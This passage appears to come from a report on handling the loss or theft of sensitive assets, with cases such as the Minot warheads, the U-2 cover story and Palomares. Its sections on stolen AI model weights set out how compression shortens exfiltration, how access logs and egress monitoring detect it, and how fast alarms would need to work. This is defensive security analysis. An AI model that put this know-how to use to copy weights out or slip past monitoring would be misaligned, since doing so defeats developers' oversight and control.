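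The two verdicts are not always interchangeable. The U.S. Navy manual's list of controlling authorities' duties links emergency replacement to an assessment of "compromise". The argument for treating the verdicts alike also depends on replacement being cheap, and other kinds of secret are often not cheap to replace.

### The warheads that nobody missed

In August 2007 the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for about a day and a half. Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota was sending old cruise missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for disposal. A B-52 bomber carried 12 missiles at a time, six on a rack, or pylon, under each wing. Staff should have replaced the nuclear warheads with dummies before each flight, but on 29 August they took out one pylon that was ready and another whose six missiles still had their nuclear warheads.

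Planners had changed which missiles were to go, but the crew in the storage area was using an out-of-date schedule. That mistake alone would have done no harm if people had carried out the remaining checks:

- The storage crew should have verified what each missile contained.
- The crew that prepared the trailer should have inspected the missiles again.
- The driver should have called the munitions control centre to confirm their status, and the centre should have looked them up in its database.
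- An officer from the bomber's crew should have inspected both pylons before the flight, but he looked only at the one with the dummies.

The bomber stood at Minot overnight, flew to Barksdale in Louisiana the next morning and stood there for about nine hours. Neither base gave it the guard that nuclear weapons require. Nobody at Minot had missed the weapons when a Barksdale crew came to unload the missiles that evening and noticed that some of them looked wrong.

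Air Force investigators blamed the people involved for ignoring established procedures and found that standards had eroded. The Air Force removed several officers from command, including the commander of the bomber wing at Minot, and withdrew dozens of airmen's certification to work with nuclear weapons. A Defense Science Board task force led by Larry Welch, a retired general, concluded in 2008 that the Air Force's attention to its nuclear work had declined over more than a decade. Minot had stored nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together, and crews had stopped checking serial numbers and signing for weapons at each handover.

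The task force's explanation is more useful than the list of individual mistakes because it shows why so many people made them on the same morning. If five independent checks each miss an error one time in ten, all five will miss it only once in 100,000. But if each crew skips its check because it trusts the previous one, five checks may be hardly better than one. Having the recipient sign for a weapon by serial number helps because they have to look at the weapon to get the number.

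The warheads stayed on Air Force property or aboard an Air Force aircraft, and no evidence emerged that an outsider had come near them. But if they had been cipher keys, the night without a proper guard would probably have been enough for a verdict of "compromise".

### How to assess the damage

A damage assessment starts by identifying what was exposed, which for a cipher key means the messages it protected. Under the 1995 U.S. Air Force instruction, communications staff identified these messages as far as they could and told the writers. The writers' own commands then reviewed the contents and reported up the chain of command any messages that affected major operations, significant plans or strategic intelligence. This division of labour is necessary because communications staff can tell when a message was sent but may not know why it matters. Reviewing telephone calls in this way was usually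 impractical, so users had to treat everything they had said while the key was in force as possibly compromised.

The assessors then consider what the adversary could understand. A drawing of an engine part may be of limited value without the recipe for the alloy. The adversary's other sources matter too, because a document that reveals little by itself can be very damaging if the adversary already has the information that completes it. Assessors may also estimate how much time the material saves the adversary, as NSA did when it judged what North Korea had gained from questioning the *Pueblo*'s crew.

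Finally, they ask what the adversary would do differently, and what the owner would have to do in response. Suppose a contractor loses a laptop containing last year's accounts, a radar's test results and a list of the radio frequencies on which the radar performs badly. The accounts may be the most embarrassing item, but an enemy can't do much with them. The test results could help it build a similar radar in several years. The enemy could use the list to jam the radar tomorrow, so the contractor should warn the radar's users about the list first and change the settings if it can.

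A damage assessment is itself a valuable secret because it shows which losses did the most harm. Exposed information also stays classified. The Air Force instruction warned against downgrading messages just because an adversary might have read them, which makes sense because other adversaries might not have.

### When to assume the worst

Assessors often assume that the adversary obtained and understood everything it could have, partly because owners tend to believe comforting explanations. During the Second World War, the German navy investigated several times whether the Allies were reading its Enigma messages. It attributed its losses to radar, spies and other causes, decided that the cipher was secure and kept using it while the Allies read much of the traffic.

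Assuming the worst can itself cause large losses. An intelligence agency that withdraws every informant named in a missing file loses all of them, even if the file has only been misplaced. If the agency abandons a listening method, the adversary may also realize that it has found something important. If the owner reacts this way to every alarm, an adversary can do considerable damage just by pretending to have stolen something.

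The owner can avoid some of this by keeping its estimate of the likelihood of compromise separate from its decisions about precautions, as the Air Force did with cipher keys. It can think a compromise unlikely and still take every cheap precaution at once, while waiting for better evidence before cancelling a weapons programme. It is also easy to overstate *L* in the earlier calculation, which includes only the harm that the precaution would prevent. A terrible loss doesn't justify an expensive response that would leave the adversary just as well off.

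### Noticing a theft when the file is still there

Because a theft of model weights leaves the original in place, a developer has to look for signs of the copying.

A developer can look for signs of theft in the access log, which records who or what opened the weights, when, from which machine and how much it read. A single entry is weak evidence of theft, because servers load the weights whenever they start. But RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require flexible access to the full weights, so a developer can restrict that access to very few accounts and investigate any other attempt. The logs have to be stored where an intruder on the server can't alter them, and kept long enough to cover the whole intrusion. If an intruder was present for six months and the logs go back 30 days, the developer cannot show that nothing happened during the first five months.

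A copy inventory lists every authorised copy of the weights, including backups, partly trained versions and any that cloud companies or customers hold. Investigators can use it to see which models were on a compromised server, and any copy inside the company that isn't on the list needs an explanation. The inventory won't help them find a thief's copy on a computer elsewhere. If each copy carries its own forensic watermark, the developer may later be able to tell which one leaked.

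Egress monitoring measures the data that leaves the network. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a server running a model does one predictable job, which makes unusual traffic easier to recognise, although normal swings in demand can obscure it. Network monitoring can't detect an employee leaving with a portable drive, a kind of theft their study doesn't cover.

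Gaps in any of these records make it likely that investigators of a serious intrusion will conclude that theft of the weights "cannot be ruled out". The damage assessment is then unusual in that assessors may disagree about whether the thief has the weights, but should assume that a thief with a readable copy can use the whole model. The developer can't replace the weights as it would a key, so the case for treating them as compromised depends on the other precautions it can still take, such as warning the government and checking what else the intruder reached.

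### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at 1 gigabit per second, about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. Compression by a factor of 16 divides these times by 16.

| Average rate | One terabyte | The same file at one-sixteenth of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 83 minutes |
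| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days |

A developer can lengthen these times by capping outgoing data, but the cap must leave room for customers' traffic. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text, or 240,000 bits. The whole service would then send an average of about 278 megabits per second, and images or video would require far more. An intruder couldn't use all of this capacity without displacing customers' replies. Still, a low cap is feasible only if the developer applies it to individual servers or separates the machines that hold the weights from those that send images and video.

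### How far the weights can shrink

Developers already compress models, but they need the compressed version to run efficiently. Brown and colleagues asked how small a model's file could be if the recipient was willing to spend computing time restoring it. They compressed two small public models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B (1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters). After restoring the models with some further training, they tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

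| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 7.9 times | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 times | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5.3 times | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 times | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

The study's headline figure of 16 times compression with little loss comes from the smaller model at 1.15 bits, which is closer to 14 times. The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at about 1.5 bits. This may be partly because the researchers restored it with only 50 million tokens of training text, compared with 1 billion for the smaller one. They also suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160 times. For that model, they measured only how closely the restored numbers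 matched the originals, not whether it could still answer questions.

These ratios also start from 16 bits per parameter. If a developer already stores its weights at 8 bits, going down to 1.15 bits shrinks the file only about seven times, and sending what was a terabyte at 1 megabit per second still takes 13 days. The figure of under six days is therefore plausible for some files but isn't a measurement of what would happen to a leading model. Even so, compression seems likely to remove much of the protection that developers expect from file size. Training a model to resist compression helped only slightly in the study, making compression 3 to 10 per cent more costly.

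To estimate how compression affects detection, Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day. These chances accumulate, as they do with repeated attempts to break in, so the chance of noticing the theft within *T* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ. For a model about the size of GPT-4, they use a *p* of 0.1 per cent and a compression factor of 32, and conclude that compression could shorten a theft from months to days. Applying the same formula to the one-terabyte file at 1 megabit per second shows how much the chance of detection depends on *p*.

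| Chance of noticing per day | Noticed within 93 days (full size) | Noticed within 5.8 days (one-sixteenth) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 9 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 61 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 99 per cent | 26 per cent |

Under the study's pessimistic assumption, the thief will probably succeed with or without compression. Compression matters most to a developer who has reasonably good monitoring and was counting on three months to notice the theft.

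The researchers acknowledge that a fixed daily chance of noticing the theft is a simplification. A thief who sends more per day should be easier to notice, and the computing work needed to compress a huge file on the developer's own machines might attract attention. But the formula is still useful for estimating how quickly the developer must notice a theft. To have a 99 per cent chance of noticing the smaller transfer before it finishes, the developer would need about a 55 per cent chance of noticing it each day. A weekly review of the logs can't provide that, so the developer needs automatic alarms and somebody on duty with permission to cut the connection.

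## Who takes charge, and how departments fail to coordinate

When an owner discovers a serious loss, several organisations usually have to act at once, and each may want to explain the loss in its own way. The American government's response to losing a U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in May 1960 is one of the best-documented failures to coordinate. Officials kept to a false account of the flight for five days, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, held the pilot, the film and much of the aircraft.

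### A weather story for every outcome

The U-2 was a CIA aircraft that photographed Soviet territory from about 70,000 feet. *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1998), the agency's own history, traces the cover story to February 1956. Richard Bissell, who ran the project, needed a public reason for basing such an odd-looking plane abroad. He chose weather research by the government's civilian aeronautics committee, which became NASA in 1958. The timing was awkward because the Air Force had just used the same excuse for camera-carrying balloons, and the Soviet government had displayed captured balloon equipment in Moscow.

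Bissell asked for a plan covering press statements, the suspension of flights and diplomatic action if the Soviets brought down a U-2. His staff wrote statements for several situations, including the pilot's capture. Even then, the United States would insist that the plane had been studying the weather. On 21 June 1956 James Killian and Edwin Land, two scientists who advised the government, suggested admitting the flights and explaining that they guarded against surprise attack. Officials put this idea aside for further thought, "which it never received", according to Pedlow and Welzenbach.

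The statement that Washington had ready for a pilot's capture also conflicted with the pilots' own instructions. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, told senators after the incident that a captured pilot was to tell the truth about anything his captors could already see from the equipment they had found. If he had to say whom he worked for, he was to name the CIA (Dulles, 1960, *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*).

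Officials expected that no pilot would be captured. In an interview quoted by the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Andrew Goodpaster, the White House aide who dealt with the CIA on the U-2 flights, recalled being told that "no pilot would survive". The CIA had evidence against this assumption. Pilots had bailed out from extreme heights and lived. Crashed U-2s tended to fall in a flat spin, which softened the impact, and after a crash in 1957 the manufacturer, Lockheed, used the wreckage to help build another flyable aircraft. The explosive charge on board was only big enough to wreck the camera, and tightly rolled film is hard to destroy.

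The weather story could hold only if the Soviets obtained no living pilot, usable film or recognisable spying equipment. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being destroyed (an invented figure), independently of the others, the chance of all three being destroyed would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. In a real crash the chances are linked, because an impact that kills the pilot is also likely to damage the equipment. Still, a planner who had asked about the film and the camera separately would have been much less confident than one who asked only whether a man could survive the fall.

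In February 1960 President Eisenhower told his intelligence advisers that his reputation for honesty was a great asset for the coming summit with Khrushchev, and that a U-2 lost during the talks could end up on display in Moscow and ruin his effectiveness. In March, Air Force experts judged that the latest Soviet missiles were highly likely to hit a U-2 at 70,000 feet if their crews had enough warning. On 9 April Soviet radar picked up a U-2 early in its flight. Pedlow and Welzenbach criticise the project's managers for not recommending an end to the flights at this point. The managers also kept the weather cover story, although they were now more likely to need it.

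According to the Eisenhower Library's document guide, *The U-2 Spy Plane Incident*, one last flight was authorised on 25 April. The flight had to take place by 1 May because the summit was to open in Paris on 16 May. Time reported that Defense Secretary Thomas Gates later told senators that nobody had raised postponing the flights with him.

### From the loss to the admission

On Sunday, 1 May, Francis Gary Powers took off from Pakistan to cross the Soviet Union from south to north. Near Sverdlovsk, about 1,200 miles inside the country, a missile exploded behind his aircraft. When he undid his seat belt, the rush of air pulled him out of the cockpit before he could reach the destruction switches. He parachuted down and was soon captured.

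The CIA learned before dawn in Washington that Soviet radar operators had stopped tracking the plane. Officials from the CIA, the Air Force and the State Department met at the CIA that day with NASA's press officer, Walter Bonney. A CIA chronology filed with Dulles's testimony shows that they knew the cover story was weak, because a navigation error or a pilot short of oxygen would hardly explain a plane so deep inside the Soviet Union. They thought the story might survive if the pilot was dead, the plane was destroyed and the Soviet government claimed it had crashed closer to the border, to hide from its own people how far it had got.

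They replaced the statement prepared in advance with one that gave the plane's base as Adana, Turkey, to conceal Pakistan's role. The CIA sent the field commander a false flight plan to match.

The written cover plan is dated Monday, 2 May 1960. Eisenhower did not believe that Powers had survived and ordered the plan to go ahead, according to the National Archives' *Cover Plan for Downed U-2 Flight* (1960). Late that day the base commander at Adana announced that a plane was missing.

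On Tuesday, 3 May, NASA said that a weather plane had disappeared on a flight inside Turkey after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen. This story could explain wreckage on the Soviet side of the border, since an unconscious pilot might have drifted across. The Americans also started a search in eastern Turkey. Before the Soviet government had said anything, State Department officials approved a set of questions and answers that the CIA had written mainly for NASA, knowing they might have to amend it depending on what the Soviets disclosed.

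On Thursday, 5 May, Khrushchev announced that Soviet forces had shot down an American aircraft that had flown into the interior of the country. He deliberately did not mention the pilot. In his memoirs, which Pedlow and Welzenbach quote, he explained that the Americans would keep telling their story as long as they thought the pilot was dead.

Eisenhower and his senior advisers were outside Washington that morning, rehearsing an evacuation. The Secretary of State was abroad, so Douglas Dillon was running the department. In an oral history published by ADST, which collects diplomats' recollections, Dillon says the President ordered that only the State Department speak about the plane. The CIA chronology also records an agreement that the department would handle all publicity.

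The arrangement lasted a few hours at most. James Hagerty, the President's press secretary, announced at noon that the facts would come from both NASA and the State Department, and suggested to Bonney that NASA hold a press conference. Goodpaster later told Dillon that he had passed on the President's instruction, but Hagerty wanted to send reporters to NASA, and when the two went to see Eisenhower, the President agreed with Hagerty. Dillon says nobody told him or Dulles. They were still working on a statement by telephone when a State Department press officer, Lincoln White, handed Dillon a news report of NASA's announcement.

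Bonney answered reporters from the prepared questions and answers. When they pressed him, he also said that NASA had grounded its U-2s for equipment checks. The U-2 unit in Turkey then had to be told to stop flying and to give the same explanation if asked. The State Department's statement kept to the weather story. Soon afterwards, the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, cabled that the pilot might be alive.

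On Friday, 6 May, White told reporters that there had been no deliberate attempt to violate Soviet airspace and that "there never has been". According to the CIA chronology, this accurately reflected what he knew. A diplomatic note of the same day, reprinted in *United States Intelligence Flights Over the Soviet Union* (1993), described an unarmed NASA weather plane and asked the Soviet government what had become of the pilot. In California that day, officials showed the press a U-2 that workers had hurriedly painted with NASA markings and a fictitious serial number, according to a NASA photograph caption (1960).

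On Saturday, 7 May, Khrushchev revealed that Powers was alive and had admitted to spying. Officials from the State Department and the CIA spent much of the day on a reply, and the President approved the final text at about six in the evening. In it, the government conceded that an unarmed U-2 had "probably" flown over Soviet territory to gather information, but falsely claimed that the authorities in Washington had not authorised such a flight. The denial made an embarrassing story alarming, because it implied that somebody could send a spy plane across the Soviet Union without the government's permission.

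On Monday, 9 May, the Secretary of State, Christian Herter, said that the President had ordered the gathering of intelligence by every possible means, and that this had sometimes included flights over Soviet territory. He added that specific missions had not needed the President's authorisation. That claim had little basis. Eisenhower had left the targets of the last flight to the CIA, and Dulles had given the final order to go. But Eisenhower had approved the flight and set its deadline, and Pedlow and Welzenbach say that he personally authorised every flight over the Soviet Union.

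On Wednesday, 11 May, Eisenhower took full responsibility in a statement to the press. He did not say whether the flights would continue, although he had accepted advice on 7 May to end them. Herter told senators that the administration held back the news so that the President could deliver it himself in Paris. The Soviet government had sent a note on 10 May accusing the United States of planning more flights. At the summit on 16 May, Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower said the flights had stopped but refused to apologise, and the conference collapsed.

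### Agreed wording, but no control over its release

Dulles denied that the departments had failed to coordinate. He told senators that the CIA and NASA had worked out NASA's statements together after conferring with the State Department. Dillon's account, given in 1987 or later, seems to contradict this, and some of its details are wrong. He remembered the plane coming down near Smolensk, but it came down near Sverdlovsk, hundreds of miles away. He also placed the State Department's press briefing after NASA's, while the CIA chronology puts it 45 minutes before.

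The two accounts can be reconciled. Officials from both departments had reviewed NASA's answers before Khrushchev spoke, but Dillon, whose department was supposed to handle publicity, had no control over whether NASA used them. Coordinating the wording helped little once the facts had changed, because NASA could still release the old text.

Dillon also had no practical way to stop a statement. NASA did not report to him, Hagerty had easier access to the President, and a change agreed in conversation at the White House did not automatically reach the people it affected. The President was entitled to change his mind about who should speak. A workable procedure would have required a call of a few minutes from Hagerty to Dillon before Hagerty telephoned NASA, and another from NASA to Dillon before it spoke to reporters.

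Secrecy made this worse, because it kept the facts from people who had to speak about them. White denied something his superiors knew to be true. Thompson learned that the plane had been shot down while listening to Khrushchev's speech and was furious that Washington had not told him, according to an embassy colleague whom ADST interviewed. Even a spokesman who isn't told where a secret plane took off needs to know which questions not to answer, because otherwise he'll probably answer them confidently and get them wrong.

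Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, was better informed. The American ambassador told him about the loss over breakfast in London, before the Soviets announced it. Ayub asked the Americans to keep to the agreed cover story, and the ambassador cabled the request to Eisenhower. The later admission surprised Ayub and left him to deal with Soviet threats to bomb Peshawar, where Powers had taken off. The Americans had an obligation to Ayub's government under the cover plan, and whoever decided to abandon the story should at least have warned him first.

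NASA also suffered for another agency's secret. In the summer of 1960 it decided to stop providing cover for the U-2, because it worried about its reputation and wanted other countries to cooperate with its space programme. It is hard to say how much its leaders had known beforehand, because the Senate committee agreed to remove a substantial part of the testimony on that point before publication, according to the CIA's *Hearing Regarding Summit Conference of May 1960 and Incidents Relating Thereto* (1960).

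### Were the officials being reasonable?

Dulles and Herter both argued that the statements made sense given what officials knew at the time. Dulles said that when a plane is overdue, the owner has to say something quickly and start a search, because silence would look suspicious. Nobody in Washington knew whether Powers was alive or whether Khrushchev wanted a public quarrel. Khrushchev had known about the flights for four years without telling his own people, and might have preferred to keep them secret.

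This is a fair defence of the first announcement. On 2 May there was some chance that the Soviet government would say nothing, and a short notice about a missing plane would have done little harm. The defence is less persuasive for the details about oxygen and Turkey, which were new claims that the Soviets could disprove.

The defence does not hold for 5 and 6 May. By then Khrushchev had ended any hope of silence, and he had described a flight into the interior, which did not fit the story that the plane had strayed over the border. The officials did not know what had happened to the pilot, so they had reason to wait, and Hagerty had made waiting easy by promising that the facts would follow as they emerged. Instead they gave reporters more detail, painted an aircraft and sent a formal note. Dillon recalled thinking that the chances of Powers being alive were "less than even". Even a one-in-five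 chance would have been a large risk to the President's credibility eleven days before a summit.

Herter also doubted that different wording would have changed the Soviet demands in Paris, because he thought the Soviet leadership had settled its position before Khrushchev left Moscow. He may be right. Dillon believed the Russians would have carried on with the summit if Eisenhower had said he knew nothing about the flight, though he admitted he couldn't tell how much difference it would have made. Dulles had offered to take the blame and resign, but he later told senators that Eisenhower had been right to accept responsibility, because a denial would have defeated itself in the long run. That judgement seems sound. The mistake was to issue two partial denials before the admission, each of which lasted only a few days.

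### What a lead agency is for

After the incident, a formal process replaced Eisenhower's informal method of approving flights. A small committee of the National Security Council (the President's forum for foreign and defence policy) received a written case for each mission, with maps, flight times and emergency landing sites. This improved decisions about whether to fly, but responding to a loss requires a different arrangement. The usual one is a lead agency with authority to direct the work of several departments.

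The lead agency's main job is to make sure that every task has an owner and that no one undoes somebody else's work. It needs an up-to-date list of who is doing what, a deputy who can act when the head is away, and a quick way to take disagreements to somebody senior enough to settle them. It also has to reconsider the plan when the facts change. In May 1960, after Khrushchev's first speech, that could have meant simply asking what the government would say if he produced the pilot.

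Public statements need tighter control than most other tasks because a department can't take them back. One office should clear every statement, and press officers in other departments should know to say nothing until it does. But investigators and technical staff should be able to preserve evidence or disconnect a computer without waiting for a committee.

### Presidential Policy Directive 41

Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama issued in July 2016, sets a standing division of labour for the US federal response to cyber incidents, with a named lead for each line of work.

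The Justice Department leads the investigation through the FBI and a joint task force on cyber crime. Investigators collect evidence, try to identify the attacker and look for ways to disrupt the operation. The Department of Homeland Security leads assistance to the victim, now through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018. CISA helps the victim remove the intruder and repair weaknesses, and it warns other organisations that may be at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads the analysis, combining what the intelligence agencies know about the attacker. A private victim remains responsible for running its own business and recovery.

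For a significant incident, the agencies can form a Unified Coordination Group, which may include the victim and other companies. An incident is significant if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, or the public's safety, liberties or confidence. The group brings the lead agencies together, but PPD-41 says the group does not change their legal authority or chains of command. Neither the FBI nor CISA can give the other orders. If they disagree, they have to take the matter to the National Security Council.

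The agencies used this arrangement in December 2020, after hackers had got into government networks through software made by SolarWinds. The FBI, CISA and the intelligence office formed a coordination group with support from the NSA. On 5 January 2021 the four issued a joint statement that the hackers were likely Russian. This was much better than the competing announcements of 1960, but the statement took weeks, and the arrangement couldn't stop President Trump from publicly suggesting in the meantime that China might be responsible.

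PPD-41 also has a sensible rule about publicity. Federal agencies will generally leave it to the victim to notify the public and other affected companies. If the government has a strong interest in making its own statement, it should coordinate with the victim as far as possible. Coordination makes contradictory statements less likely, although "as far as possible" doesn't settle who decides if the two disagree.

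### How much of the arrangement remains

No president had publicly revoked PPD-41 by the end of 2025. Such a directive stays in force until a president changes or replaces it, possibly without publishing the new text. A company that depends on the arrangement in 2026 should therefore confirm it with its contacts at the FBI and CISA rather than rely on the 2016 document alone.

The organisations that carry out PPD-41 have changed more than its text. CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. That August, the Director of National Intelligence announced a reorganisation that would move the work of the cyber intelligence centre named in the directive into other offices. The work may continue, but a telephone list from 2024 is probably out of date, and CISA may have fewer people to send to a victim.

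Some responsibilities also overlap within the White House. PPD-41 gives policy coordination to the staff of the National Security Council. In January 2021, Congress created the position of National Cyber Director, whose duties include coordinating the government's response to major cyberattacks. The two offices can work together well, but a victim that receives different requests from each may not know which to follow.

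### Applying the roles to stolen model weights

A theft of weights from a private laboratory would only partly fit PPD-41. The theft is a cyber incident if the thief broke in through a network, and a theft of trade secrets regardless of the method. The FBI can investigate both. The directive fits less well if an employee walks out with the weights on a portable drive, because CISA may then have no intruder to remove from the network.

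| Task | Likely lead | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Find the thief and preserve evidence | FBI | Needs the developer's cooperation or a court order; has little direct power abroad |
| Remove the intruder and warn similar companies | CISA | Generally cannot force a private developer to accept help |
| Find out which government has the weights and what it intends | Intelligence agencies | May be unable to share the answer with staff who lack security clearances |
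| Judge what the stolen model can do | PPD-41 names nobody | The best knowledge is with the developer, which has an interest in the answer |
| Inform the public | Usually the developer | No one has clear authority to stop a mistaken statement by the company |

The gap in the fourth row affects the other tasks. The government rates the severity of a cyber incident by its likely harm, but a theft of model weights may at first do no visible harm. Whether the theft counts as significant depends on what someone could do with the model, for example whether it can find unknown software flaws or give useful help with a biological weapon, and the agencies can't judge that from network logs.

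The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the obvious body to advise the FBI on the risks of a stolen model. The department created it in June 2025 by renaming and redirecting the US AI Safety Institute, and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing models. CAISI tests models for risks in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons under voluntary agreements with developers. If it has already tested the stolen model, it can give the FBI an informed answer on the first day. Otherwise, it will need access to the model and perhaps several weeks to test it.

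Other agencies know more about particular dangers. The Energy Department's nuclear security staff can judge whether a model reveals useful information about nuclear weapons, which CAISI's civilian staff may not be cleared to discuss. The NSA, which set up an AI Security Center in 2023, can judge how much the model would help an adversary's hackers. Their assessments could differ, so somebody has to combine them. CAISI seems the best choice, with the others supplying classified annexes, because it is the most likely to know the developer's staff and to have seen the model before.

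The developer must take part in the assessment but should not have the final say. Its engineers know the most about the model, including any tests the company hasn't published. But they also have reasons to play down the danger, since a frightening assessment could alarm customers and investors. The military rules for cipher keys dealt with the same conflict of interest by giving the verdict to someone outside the unit that had lost the keys.

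The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to help bring AI into the standards and methods of incident-response teams, and CISA to revise its response guides to cover AI systems. It also proposed a centre, led by Homeland Security, for sharing information about AI security threats. These preparations are useful, but they do not put anyone in command of the response to a theft. Putting one senior official in charge of AI would not do so either, unless the appointment also settled whether that official could overrule the FBI on timing, decide how serious the theft was, and approve public statements.

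Britain divides the work in a similar way. The National Cyber Security Centre handles the technical response to serious incidents, the National Crime Agency investigates, and the AI Security Institute tests models. The people who know most about a model's dangers do not normally run the cyber response there either.

### Who can ask cloud companies to act

A thief needs a great deal of computing power to run a large model for many users, and may rent it from a cloud company. Anyone, including the developer, can ask the company to look for stolen weights or suspend a suspicious customer. The company's terms of service usually let it suspend customers who break the law, but it may still refuse because it can't easily see what a customer is running and could be sued for suspending the wrong one.

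The FBI has stronger tools. It can require an American provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while it seeks a court order, and it can obtain warrants to search or seize data. Courts have occasionally gone further. In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that a court had allowed the FBI to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned American servers without first telling the owners. It's uncertain whether a court would approve deleting a copy of model weights this way, particularly if the computer's owner had downloaded the file without knowing it was stolen.

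CISA can warn cloud companies and give them technical details to search for, but it has no general power to make them shut down a customer. The Commerce Department might act through export controls, but in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind a January 2025 rule that would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed model weights. An official who wants to stop a foreign company from using stolen weights may therefore have to rely on sanctions or older trade rules written for other purposes. When the computers are abroad, the United States depends on the foreign provider's goodwill or the other country's courts, and neither is likely to help if that country's government ordered the theft.

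One office, normally the FBI, should send all requests to cloud companies, with the developer supplying the technical description of the file. Otherwise a provider could receive one request to suspend an account and another to leave it running so that investigators can watch the thief. The FBI will often have good reason to watch, while the developer will want the model switched off immediately. Neither should decide alone, because the right choice depends on how dangerous the model is and how quickly the thief could copy it elsewhere.

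### Arrangements to make before a theft

The government help that RAND thought developers would need to reach SL5 would also be valuable after a theft. If several people at the developer already have security clearances, an intelligence agency can tell them what it knows. If CAISI already has test results for the model, it doesn't have to negotiate access during an emergency. The company and the FBI can agree in advance whom to call at night, what evidence the company will preserve and who may disconnect which systems.

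Developers have reasons to be cautious about such arrangements. An agency that learns about a company's weaknesses might pass them to a regulator, and foreign customers may distrust a company that works closely with American intelligence. Clearances can also divide a laboratory's staff, many of whom are foreign citizens. A written agreement can limit some of these problems by stating what the government may do with the information. It should also name the person on each side who clears public statements, and a deputy in case that person is away. Bissell was out of town for most of the day the U-2 went missing, and Herter was in Turkey when Khrushchev announced the loss.

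## Finding and recovering a lost object

If the missing asset is a physical object, the official in charge can try to recover it, have it destroyed where it lies, ask whoever controls the place to return it, or leave it there. The United States has at times had to leave even nuclear weapons. In 1958 the crew of a damaged bomber dropped one into the water near Tybee Island, Georgia, and the Air Force gave up after several searches. In 1965 an attack aircraft fell off an aircraft carrier in the Philippine Sea, and the Navy never recovered the aircraft, its pilot or its nuclear bomb.

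### Comparing the choices

The decision to attempt a recovery depends on how much an adversary would gain from the object, how likely the attempt is to succeed, how many people it would endanger and what it would reveal. Owners can easily overlook what the attempt would reveal. Anyone who sees a fleet of salvage ships knows roughly where to look, and a government that receives an urgent request about the object learns that it is worth studying.

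Suppose a surveillance drone has come down in shallow water off a neutral country, and its owner estimates that losing it to an adversary would do $200 million of harm. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the owner does nothing, the adversary has a 50 per cent chance of getting the drone. Any attempt to deal with it would attract attention, so a failed attempt would raise that chance to 80 per cent. A salvage team would succeed 70 per cent of the time and cost $15 million. An air strike would succeed 60 per cent of the time and cost $5 million. A request to the neutral government would succeed 40 per cent of the time and cost almost nothing.

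| Choice | Chance that the adversary gets the drone | Expected harm | Cost of the attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvage | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 per cent | $48 million | $15 million | $63 million |
| Air strike | 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 per cent | $64 million | $5 million | $69 million |
| Request | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent | $96 million | About zero | $96 million |
| Leave it | 50 per cent | $100 million | Zero | $100 million |

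Salvage does slightly better than a strike, but the difference is too small to rely on. The table also omits the neutral country's anger at a strike and any useful fragments the strike might leave behind. The choice depends most on the adversary's chance of finding the drone unaided. If that is 10 per cent rather than 50, leaving the drone alone has an expected cost of $20 million and is clearly the best choice.

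The table doesn't assign a value to danger to people. It is probably better to set a separate limit on that danger by deciding beforehand what risks a crew may take to protect this particular secret.

Leaving a lost object in place is safer in deep water, but someone else may still be able to reach it. In 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine from more than three miles down.

### Four hydrogen bombs over Palomares

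On 17 January 1966 an American B-52 bomber collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling at 31,000 feet over the south-east coast of Spain. The bomber was on one of the regular patrols that kept nuclear weapons in the air, ready for use. Seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft died. Four hydrogen bombs fell on and around Palomares, a farming village of about 2,000 people that was missing from many maps.

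*Palomares Summary Report* (Place, Cobb and Defferding, 1975) is the fullest official account of the Palomares accident. Searchers found the first bomb on the evening of the accident, about 900 feet from the beach and only slightly damaged. They found two more the next morning, one west of the village and one inside its limits. The conventional explosive in both had gone off on impact. The bombs' design prevented a nuclear explosion, but the blasts scattered plutonium over fields and houses. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

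The fourth bomb was missing, and President Johnson told the Secretary of Defense to do everything possible to find it. By the end of January more than 650 Americans were at the site, about 200 of them searching on foot. The searchers walked in lines, fingertip to fingertip, and covered the main search areas an average of five times. For the first week they had no adequate map to plot the ground they had covered. The district was full of wells and abandoned mine shafts, so a specialist from the US Bureau of Mines came to inspect them for signs that something had fallen in.

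A team of experts theorized that the bomb had hit something in the air, that its explosive had gone off there, and that the casing had drifted out to sea under its parachutes. The bomb was in the sea, as the team thought, but it was essentially intact, so the explosive had not gone off.

### The fisherman's position

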